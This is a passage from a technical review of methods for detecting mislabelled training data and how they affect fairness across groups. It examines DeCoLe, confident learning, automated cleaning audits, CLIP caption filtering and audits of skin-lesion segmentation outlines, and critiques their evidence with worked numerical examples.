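Suppose the 500 majority posts recorded as hateful have an average probability of 0.80, and the 100 minority posts recorded as hateful have an average of 0.50. A minority post recorded as not hateful has a probability of 0.60. DeCoLe deletes it, because 0.60 is above the minority's threshold of 0.50. A single threshold for both groups would be (500 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.50) / 600 = 0.75, and the post would stay in the data. If the minority's negative threshold is 0.20, DeCoLe also deletes minority posts recorded as hateful with a probability of 0.20 or less. It keeps minority posts between 0.20 and 0.50, whatever their label.

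Whether DeCoLe is right to delete the post depends on why the minority's threshold is so low. If annotators overlooked much of the hate speech about the minority, the classifier learned to give all such posts lower probabilities, and 0.60 is high for this group. But the threshold could also be 0.50 because the classifier had too few posts to learn from, even if every label were right. A post with a probability of 0.60 could then easily be harmless.

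In DeCoLe, a poor model of the minority cannot cause deletions from the majority, as it can in the two-model filter by Zhang and colleagues. DeCoLe also does not limit how many examples it deletes from a group.

Two years later, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025) proved in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* that DeCoLe flags every wrong label and no correct ones under two conditions. Each error rate in each group must be below one half, and each classifier must give every example exactly the probability that its group's error rates imply. A second theorem allows the classifiers' probabilities to deviate from these values, as long as none crosses a threshold.

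This makes no allowance for variation in scores when all the errors are in the same direction. In the hiring records, the 30 wronged B applicants score 0.8, which is also the threshold. If their scores varied evenly around 0.8, about half would fall below it and DeCoLe would miss them. A better classifier would not necessarily help. When a manager marks down qualified applicants at random, the wronged applicants have the same range of scores as those who kept their positive labels. A threshold set at the average score of those who kept their labels therefore catches only the wronged applicants who score above that average.

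### The synthetic check

Before using real data, Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples with two features, 70% of them from the majority. In the 2023 version, they treated the positive label as a benefit, like a job offer, and mislabeled 40% of the minority's true positives as negative and 20% of the majority's true negatives as positive. They also flipped 5% of the labels among the minority's true negatives and the majority's true positives.

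The features relate to the label differently in the two groups. The line that best separates positives from negatives in one group is almost at right angles to the best line for the other, and the minority's positives lie close to the majority's negatives. A single linear classifier therefore misclassifies many of the minority's positives even without label errors, and label errors make this worse.

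Ordinary confident learning left the minority with a higher false negative rate (the share of true positives recorded as negative) than random deletion did. Random deletion leaves this rate unchanged on average, but a filter raises it by deleting a larger share of the correctly labeled positives than of the mislabeled ones. Suppose the minority has 100 true positives, 40 of them recorded as negative. If the filter deletes 4 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60, the rate rises from 40% to 47% (36 of 76). In the test, confident learning deleted many of the minority's correctly labeled positives. DeCoLe substantially reduced both the minority's false negatives and the majority's false positives.

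The 2025 paper gives exact figures for several error rates, averaged over 20 runs. The table shows the results when 30% of the minority's positives and 20% of the majority's negatives had the wrong label.

| Filter | Minority's wrong labels found | Minority's kept labels still wrong | Majority's wrong labels found | Majority's kept labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 9% | 17.6% | 10% | 12.5% |
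| Co-teaching | 34% | 13.1% | 57% | 5.9% |
| Confident learning | 34% | 13.1% | 59% | 5.5% |
| DeCoLe | 69% | 6.1% | 70% | 4.1% |

Random deletion hardly changes the share of wrong labels, so its row also describes the data before filtering. Confident learning lowered that share in both groups but widened the gap between them from 5.1 points to 7.6. DeCoLe narrowed the gap to 2.0 points and left the majority with slightly cleaner labels than confident learning did. The figures imply that roughly half of the minority labels that confident learning deleted were correct.

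(In another setting, with error rates of 40% and 10%, the published figures look unreliable. Random deletion left 37% of the minority's labels wrong, but the stated error rates imply about 22%.)

DeCoLe still missed about 30% of the wrong labels on data so easy to classify that a straight line can sort about 98% of the minority's examples correctly. The averaged threshold probably explains most of the misses. With these error rates, an ideal classifier would give the minority's true positives a score of 0.70, and the threshold would be 0.66, so even small variations in the scores push many wrong labels below it.

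Li and colleagues also tried giving both groups the same error rate. When that rate was 20%, DeCoLe found 73% of the minority's wrong labels and confident learning found 41%. Much of DeCoLe's advantage must therefore come from training separate classifiers for groups whose features relate to the label differently, and not from handling unequal error rates. None of the synthetic settings covers groups whose features relate to the label in the same way. Separate training would help less there and would still leave the minority's classifier with less data.

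### Two sets of labels for hate speech

The real labels come from about 50,000 YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments that Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States to rate for *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020). Li and colleagues use the answers to one survey question, which asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, as the ordinary labels. Their careful labels come from a score that combines more specific questions, such as whether the comment humiliates people, dehumanises them or calls for violence. Li and colleagues describe the score as covering eight dimensions. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists ten items, including the direct question about hate speech.

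The score comes from a statistical model of how people choose ratings. Let $p_{nijk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the rating $k$ on item $i$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the comment's hatefulness, the score the researchers want. The item's difficulty, $\delta_i$, varies because far more comments are insulting than genocidal. The term $\alpha_j$ measures how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and $\tau_k$ measures how rarely people move up to rating $k$ from the one below. Each comment went to several raters and each rater saw 26 comments, so the ratings overlap enough to estimate a rater's reluctance separately from the content of the comments. The researchers also excluded some raters, including those who answered too randomly, too quickly or too uniformly, which left 8,472 of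 the 11,143 raters and 39,565 comments.

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared posts about young adults with posts about seniors. The groups in this test are the people the posts are about, not the people who wrote or annotated them. A wrong label harms seniors, for instance, if a moderation system trained on it leaves hateful posts about them online.

Li and colleagues ran each test five times. The filters used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. DeCoLe found clearly more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with similar precision (the share of deletions that were right). For both groups, it also reduced the false negative rate, the share of hateful posts in the cleaned data labeled "not hateful", more than confident learning did.

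A filter that finds more wrong labels at the same precision also deletes more correct ones. If half of all deletions are mistakes, a filter that removes 600 wrong labels instead of 300 also removes 600 correct ones instead of 300. This may leave too few correctly labeled examples from a small group.

The test cannot show whether this matters, because Li and colleagues evaluate the cleaned dataset, not the accuracy of a model trained on it. The 2025 paper does the same, so neither shows whether deletion made a trained model better or worse for any group, including the majority. Cleaner labels do not guarantee a better model. If most of the deleted posts contained coded insults, for example, the remaining labels would be more accurate, but a model would have fewer examples from which to learn the codes.

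The 2025 paper repeats the test with more groups. It divides posts by the sexuality (four groups), race (three) or gender (two) of the people they are about, and each group has at least 3,000 posts. DistilBERT, a compact language model, turned each post into 768 numbers, and the filters used neural networks trained on these numbers. Li and colleagues compared DeCoLe with confident learning, Co-teaching and random deletion.

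For all nine groups, DeCoLe found the largest share of the hateful posts recorded as not hateful. When Li and colleagues also counted posts wrongly recorded as hateful, DeCoLe came first for eight groups and second for posts about men. They nevertheless write in their introduction that the method improves detection for every group without compromising any. The exception is small, but it means that separate models did not help every group.

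These results deserve more weight than the synthetic ones because people made the errors. Both theorems assume that the chance of an error depends only on the group and the true label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors in hate speech labels probably depend on other factors too, but DeCoLe still did better than the alternatives for most groups. However, the tests only compare filters with each other, and all of them could miss the same coded insults.

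Li and colleagues first presented DeCoLe as a way to delete examples. By 2025, in their second paper, they used it to flag examples for further scrutiny, which can mean deletion or human review. Review costs more than deletion, but reviewers can keep correct labels that DeCoLe flagged by mistake and fix wrong ones, so the group loses no data.

### Whether the careful labels deserve to count as truth

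The two sets of hate speech labels are not independent, because the same crowd workers produced both and the careful score includes their answers to the direct question. If nearly all the workers misread a coded insult, they will probably also give it low ratings on the specific questions. The careful label will then agree with the ordinary one, and the test will count both as correct.

The adjustment for raters does not solve this problem, because it has one term for each rater's general reluctance and none for reluctance that depends on whom a comment is about. Suppose two comments, one about young adults and one about seniors, both have a true hatefulness of 1, but every rater is less willing to see hatred of seniors. This lowers the left-hand side of the formula by 1 for the second comment. The model has no separate term for that drop, so it gives the comment a hatefulness score of 0.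 If the cut-off for hate speech is 0.5, the careful label is "not hateful". Judged against that label, a filter that correctly flagged the comment as mislabelled would appear to have made a mistake.

The careful labels are better suited to revealing other errors. A rater who is reluctant to call anything hateful has a high $\alpha_j$, which the model accounts for. Asking specific questions makes raters' personal definitions of hate speech matter less, and combining several people's answers reduces the effect of carelessness. The tests therefore measure how well DeCoLe finds these kinds of errors, which may or may not be more common for one group. They reveal much less about prejudices that most raters share, which are a main reason to worry about label bias. The corpus records the raters' demographic characteristics, so researchers could at least check whether ratings of comments about a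 group depend on the rater's demographics.

A comment may also have no single correct label. Sachdeva and colleagues place the corpus in a line of research that treats disagreement between raters as information, and they cite the view that different judgments of offensive language can all be correct. Kennedy and colleagues measure hatefulness on a continuous scale because they think a yes-or-no label discards too much information. DeCoLe requires yes-or-no labels, so someone must choose a cut-off, and moving it changes which ordinary labels count as errors. For comments close to the cut-off, a contradiction between the two labels is weak evidence that the annotators made a mistake.

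Hateful comments are also much more common in this dataset than in ordinary posts. Hate speech makes up 1% or less of online communication, so the researchers oversampled comments that a model had predicted to be hateful. A filter that works on this dataset may delete a larger share of correct labels when applied to ordinary posts.

### School results as a second set of labels

Few datasets contain ordinary labels, better labels and group membership together. Li and colleagues attribute this to privacy concerns, organisations' fear of liability and the cost of careful labelling.

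*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset of students in which the better labels are their actual school results. The biased labels come from people who were shown some of each student's characteristics and asked to predict whether the student would succeed. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), Lenders and Calders primed these participants in a way that produced bias against male students.

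Unlike the hate speech corpus, this dataset can reveal a prejudice that all the participants shared, because the outcomes do not come from the people who made the biased judgments. However, the bias is partly a planted error, since the researchers induced it and chose its direction, while the participants' judgments determined which students it affected.

A wrong prediction also isn't necessarily biased. If even the best judge could predict only 80% of the results from the available characteristics, a fifth of a perfectly fair judge's labels would contradict the outcomes. A filter using the same characteristics couldn't reliably find those labels, so its recall would look poor even if it removed all the bias. Exam results may also reflect earlier disadvantages, which *ProbLog4Fairness* explicitly leaves aside.

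*ProbLog4Fairness* tests a method that models bias instead of deleting examples. The user writes a small probabilistic program that describes how bias may have changed the labels, and training accounts for that description. The method had a higher F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on the real outcomes than the other fairness methods it was compared with. The gap between male and female students in its predictions was also close to the gap in their actual results. But the method fell further short of the best achievable result than it did in other experiments, probably because the participants had biases that the program did not describe.

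When the researchers scored the same models against the biased labels, the competing methods appeared to do better than they did. Wick and colleagues found a similar distortion in simulations, but in this study the biased labels came from people.

*ABCFair* uses the same data to compare fairness methods, with groups defined by sex and by parents' education. Researchers tested the filters described so far, including DeCoLe, on other datasets. The school data would allow a fairly simple test of the question that both DeCoLe papers leave open. Researchers could filter the biased judgments, train a model on what remains, and measure its accuracy against students' real results, separately for male and female students.

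## Audits of filters and automatic cleaning on real datasets

Researchers who audit a cleaning tool on real data can count the labels it flags in each group and compare models trained with and without the cleaning, but they can't tell which flags were right. Suppose a share $e$ of a group's labels is wrong, and the tool flags a share $d$ of the wrong labels and a share $w$ of the correct ones. The share of the group's labels that it flags is then

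$$f = e\,d + (1-e)\,w$$

An audit measures only $f$, the share of each group's labels that are flagged. In DeCoLe's synthetic tests, ordinary confident learning found 59% of the majority's wrong labels and 34% of the minority's. If 10% of the majority's labels and 17% of the minority's were wrong, then at those detection rates, and with no mistaken flags, it would flag about 6% of the labels in each group, and an auditor would see no difference between them.

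### Automatic cleaning of five standard datasets

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, trained 26,400 models to test how routine cleaning affects fairness. They used Adult, Folktables, German Credit, a larger set of credit records and a set of heart patients' measurements, and grouped people by sex, race or age. They planted no errors in the data, and used cleaning tools that filled in missing values, replaced extreme values and corrected suspected label errors.

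To find label errors, they used cleanlab, a software library for confident learning, and flipped every training label it flagged. Because they corrected labels instead of deleting examples, their results are only indirect evidence about filters.

In most comparisons, cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels than of the disadvantaged group's. Guha and colleagues suspect that the tools mainly detect the kinds of errors that affect the majority, and they don't conclude that the privileged group had worse labels. Similarly, in the hiring records, confident learning with a single threshold missed every wrong label in group B.

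In the heart data, 57.7% of the labels that the tool flagged as wrong for men were favourable, compared with 52.2% for women. If the flags were right, the label errors slightly favoured men.

Only 3,000 of the 26,400 models were trained to study label errors, 100 with cleaning and 100 without for each combination of five datasets and three model types. Adult and Folktables are each split once by sex and once by race, which brings the total to 21 comparisons. The table counts how often each of two fairness gaps changed significantly. The predictive parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of accepted people who deserved to be accepted.

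| | Gap narrowed | No clear change | Gap widened | Gap narrowed and accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Predictive parity | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 21 comparisons and fell in five. The demographic parity gap widened in more than three quarters of them.

These gaps can easily move in opposite directions. Guha and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming less conservative after the cleaning. In a hypothetical example, 32% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, and cleaning raises the share of high earners the model accepts from 50% to 80% among men and from 35% to 75% among women. The equal opportunity gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. But accepted high earners now make up 25.6% of all men and 8.3% of all women, up from 16% and 3.9%. The demographic parity gap therefore grows from 12 points to 17, even if the model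 accepts no low earners.

The evidence for the warning in the paper's title comes mostly from the other two kinds of cleaning, since only 21 of every 318 comparisons involve label errors. Across all three kinds, cleaning widened a fairness gap in 25% to 32% of comparisons, depending on the model, and narrowed one in 14% to 16%. Guha and colleagues also found that at least one cleaning technique improved both fairness and accuracy in 17 of 60 combinations of dataset, group, fairness measure and error type.

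They left the test labels as recorded, so accuracy here means agreement with the original labels. In all five comparisons where accuracy fell, the equal opportunity gap narrowed. The cleaning may have made those models worse while spreading their mistakes more evenly across groups, or it may have removed a bias that the test labels still contain. The accuracy figures also combine all groups, so they don't show how accuracy changed for each one.

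The label-error results are not very stable either. In a shorter 2023 version of the study, correcting label errors raised accuracy in 19 of 21 comparisons and never lowered it, but narrowed only 10 of the 42 equal opportunity and predictive parity gaps, compared with 24 of 42 in the later version. Guha and colleagues fixed a bug in the benchmarking software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning technique, but it is unclear whether the bug explains the change. The significance tests may also overstate the certainty of the results, because the 100 models in each setting came from only 20 different splits of the data.

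### Captions that don't match their pictures

In collections of pictures from the web, the caption serves as the label. Many captions are wrong, for instance because a website owner wrote them to attract search engines and not to describe the picture. A common filter uses CLIP, which converts the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and measures how well they match:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

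The filter deletes pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited it on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting training data. The threshold of 0.243 keeps the best-matching 30%. This is much like loss trimming with τ at 0.3, except that the scores come from an outside model. Because the filter deletes the other 70%, it must delete some correct captions if fewer than 70% are wrong.

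DataComp doesn't record anyone's gender or race, so Hong and colleagues inferred them. They searched captions for identity words, used software to detect the language, and compared faces with a database of people who had reported their own gender and race. The table gives some of the resulting exclusion rates. The rate for other languages is derived from the overall and English rates.

| Pairs | Excluded |
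|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| Caption in English | 52% |
| Caption in another language | about 80% |
| Caption mentions a woman or women | 39% |
| Face matched to women | 75% |
| Face matched to men | 72% |
| Face matched to Black women | 71% |
| Face matched to Black men | 65% |

Language makes by far the largest difference. English captions make up 36% of the pairs before filtering and about 57% afterwards. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give an accurate Thai caption a low score. But captions in some languages may also be worse on average. In the formula above, the first explanation corresponds to a high $w$ and the second to a high $e$, and they can't be told apart from the exclusion rate alone.

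The difference between men and women is much smaller, at 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points based on about 5,500 face pictures. A commercial face-analysis program gave a similar difference of 3.8 points. It counted 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

The low exclusion rate for captions that mention women is consistent with this. The search used English words, so the fair comparison is with the 52% for English captions, and a caption that names what is in the picture probably matches it better than most captions do.

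Hong and colleagues describe the filter as generally removing at higher rates the groups that were already scarce. The results for language and gender fit this pattern, but those for race fit only partly. The filter excluded pictures matched to Asian people most often, followed by white, Latino and Black people. Because white people appear in 67% of the pictures, Latino and Black people gained share even though they are smaller groups. Among captions with identity words, the filter excluded those that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people at higher rates than the others.

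Some of the filter's pass rates follow stereotypes. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they also mentioned women. The pictures differed too, so this doesn't prove that CLIP would score two equally accurate captions differently. But the pattern makes the score a doubtful standard of correctness, like the output of the pretrained model that scored a qualified B applicant too low.

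Text-quality filters raise a related concern, although they target poor writing rather than wrong labels. Hong and colleagues cite earlier findings that the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured writing from larger schools in richer, urban areas. Another team found that filtering C4, a large collection of web text, with a list of banned words disproportionately removed mentions of marginalised groups.

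Later work has improved the mismatch score but has not measured its effect on groups. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, add two comparisons with similar examples. In their illustration, a picture of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". Their method, LEMoN, finds similar pictures and checks whether their captions resemble this one. It then finds similar captions and checks whether their pictures resemble the train. The score is

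$$s = d(\text{picture},\text{caption}) + \beta\,s_{\text{captions}} + \gamma\,s_{\text{pictures}}$$

where $d$ is the CLIP mismatch and the other two terms are average distances to the neighbours' captions and pictures. Neighbours that are far away, or whose own captions look wrong, count for less.

LEMoN's gain over CLIP alone varied by dataset. On chest X-rays with 40% of the reports swapped, LEMoN ranked a wrong pair as more suspect than a correct one 70% of the time, compared with 64% for CLIP alone. On one set of ordinary photographs the figures were 96% and 94%, and on another CLIP alone did slightly better. Comparing a pair with its neighbours could also disadvantage a small group. If a photograph shows a wedding custom that is rare in the collection, its nearest neighbours will be other kinds of wedding, and an accurate caption will look out of place among theirs.

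Zhang and colleagues used LEMoN and the CLIP mismatch separately to pick the cleanest million of 2.9 million pairs from a web collection without planted errors. Models trained on either selection were less accurate on average than one trained on all the pairs, though this may be because they had less data.

### Disagreement over outlines

A medical image can have thousands of labels, each marking one pixel as inside or outside a lesion. In a May 2026 segmentation study, Parikh and colleagues apply confident learning to each pixel and count the pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the annotation. They divide this count by the area that either the annotator or the model marks as lesion, so that large backgrounds don't hide the errors, and average the result over each group's images. To see whether the outlines tend to be too tight or too loose, they also subtract the pixels that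 the annotator seems to have missed from those the annotator seems to have wrongly included.

To test the audit, the researchers shrank some of the outlines in women's portraits and left men's alone. The estimated error rate for men stayed near 3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were too small, and to 15.0% when half were. The audit also correctly showed that the outlines were too tight. When all the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw them that way, so this kind of audit can miss a bias that affects every label in a group.

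The same experiment shows that a fairness gap can be badly misleading when the test labels are biased. Parikh and colleagues measured overlap, the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines divided by the total area the two cover together. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the gap in overlap between men and women was 11.4 points against the recorded outlines and 5.5 against the true ones. When three quarters were shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 against the recorded outlines but rose to 17.0 against the true ones. Guha and colleagues also measured gaps using recorded labels, so some of the changes they found could be misleading in the same way.

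Parikh and colleagues ran the audit on IMA++, a set of skin-lesion images in which several people outlined each lesion, before adding any bias. They estimated error rates of 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, where the outlines tended to be too tight. They warn that these rates are only a proxy without independently verified outlines, because the model may be wrong or badly calibrated and lesions on darker skin may be harder to outline.

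Lesion size could also produce such a difference. If an annotator draws every outline one pixel too tight, the missing ring is 4.9% of the area of a round lesion with a radius of 40 pixels, but 9.8% of one with a radius of 20 pixels, though the annotator was equally careful with both. Parikh and colleagues report that annotated lesions get smaller from the lightest to the darkest skin tones. Some of that trend may be annotation error, but if the lesions are in fact smaller, part of the gap between 13.9% and 27.2% comes from the way the rate is calculated. The skin tones are also estimates from the images, and the sample includes no brown or dark skin.

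One result from the portraits counts against deleting suspicious labels. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, Parikh and colleagues trained a model that ignored all the pixels along the edges of women's outlines, including the correct labels in the other half. Average overlap with the true outlines fell from 93.1% to 91.5%, and the gap between men and women widened from 5.5 to 7.9 points.

Parikh and colleagues' method tells the model which group each outline comes from during training, so it can learn the two annotation styles separately. The model then draws every new outline in the men's style. This raised overlap to 96.8% and cut the gap to 0.5 points. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels, so they recommend running the audit first and choosing the reference group after inspection or expert validation.

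### Review instead of deletion

Human review of flagged labels avoids the data loss that comes with deletion. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding label errors has other uses, such as revealing systematic mistakes that better data collection could prevent. In a small review of four datasets without planted errors, they checked by hand the 200 images that LEMoN ranked as most suspicious and the 200 that the CLIP mismatch did. The person checking didn't know which method had selected an image. LEMoN's selection contained more real errors on all four.

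The synthetic tests of DeCoLe give a rough idea of how long human review would take and how many label errors it would catch. The tests included 3,000 minority examples, about 530 of them with wrong labels. Ordinary confident learning flagged about 340 examples, 180 with wrong labels and 160 with correct ones. If a reviewer needs two minutes per example, which is only a guess and far too low for many medical images, checking them would take about 11 hours. An accurate reviewer would correct the 180 wrong labels and keep the 160 correct examples that automatic filtering would delete. The other 350 wrong labels would stay in the data because the method didn't flag them for review.

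Checking a random sample of unflagged examples would at least reveal that problem. About 13% of the unflagged minority labels are wrong, so checking 300 would find about 39 errors and give an estimated range of roughly 9% to 17% for the error rate. This would take another 10 hours. Together, the two checks give estimates of $e$, $d$ and $w$ for the minority. Doing the same for the majority would show whether the filter works equally well for both groups.

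As with a reference set, review helps only if the reviewer doesn't share the original labeller's prejudice. Hiding the applicant's group and the first manager's decision from the reviewer would help if the reviewer's prejudice depends on knowing the group, but not if the reviewer undervalues the kinds of experience that B applicants tend to have.
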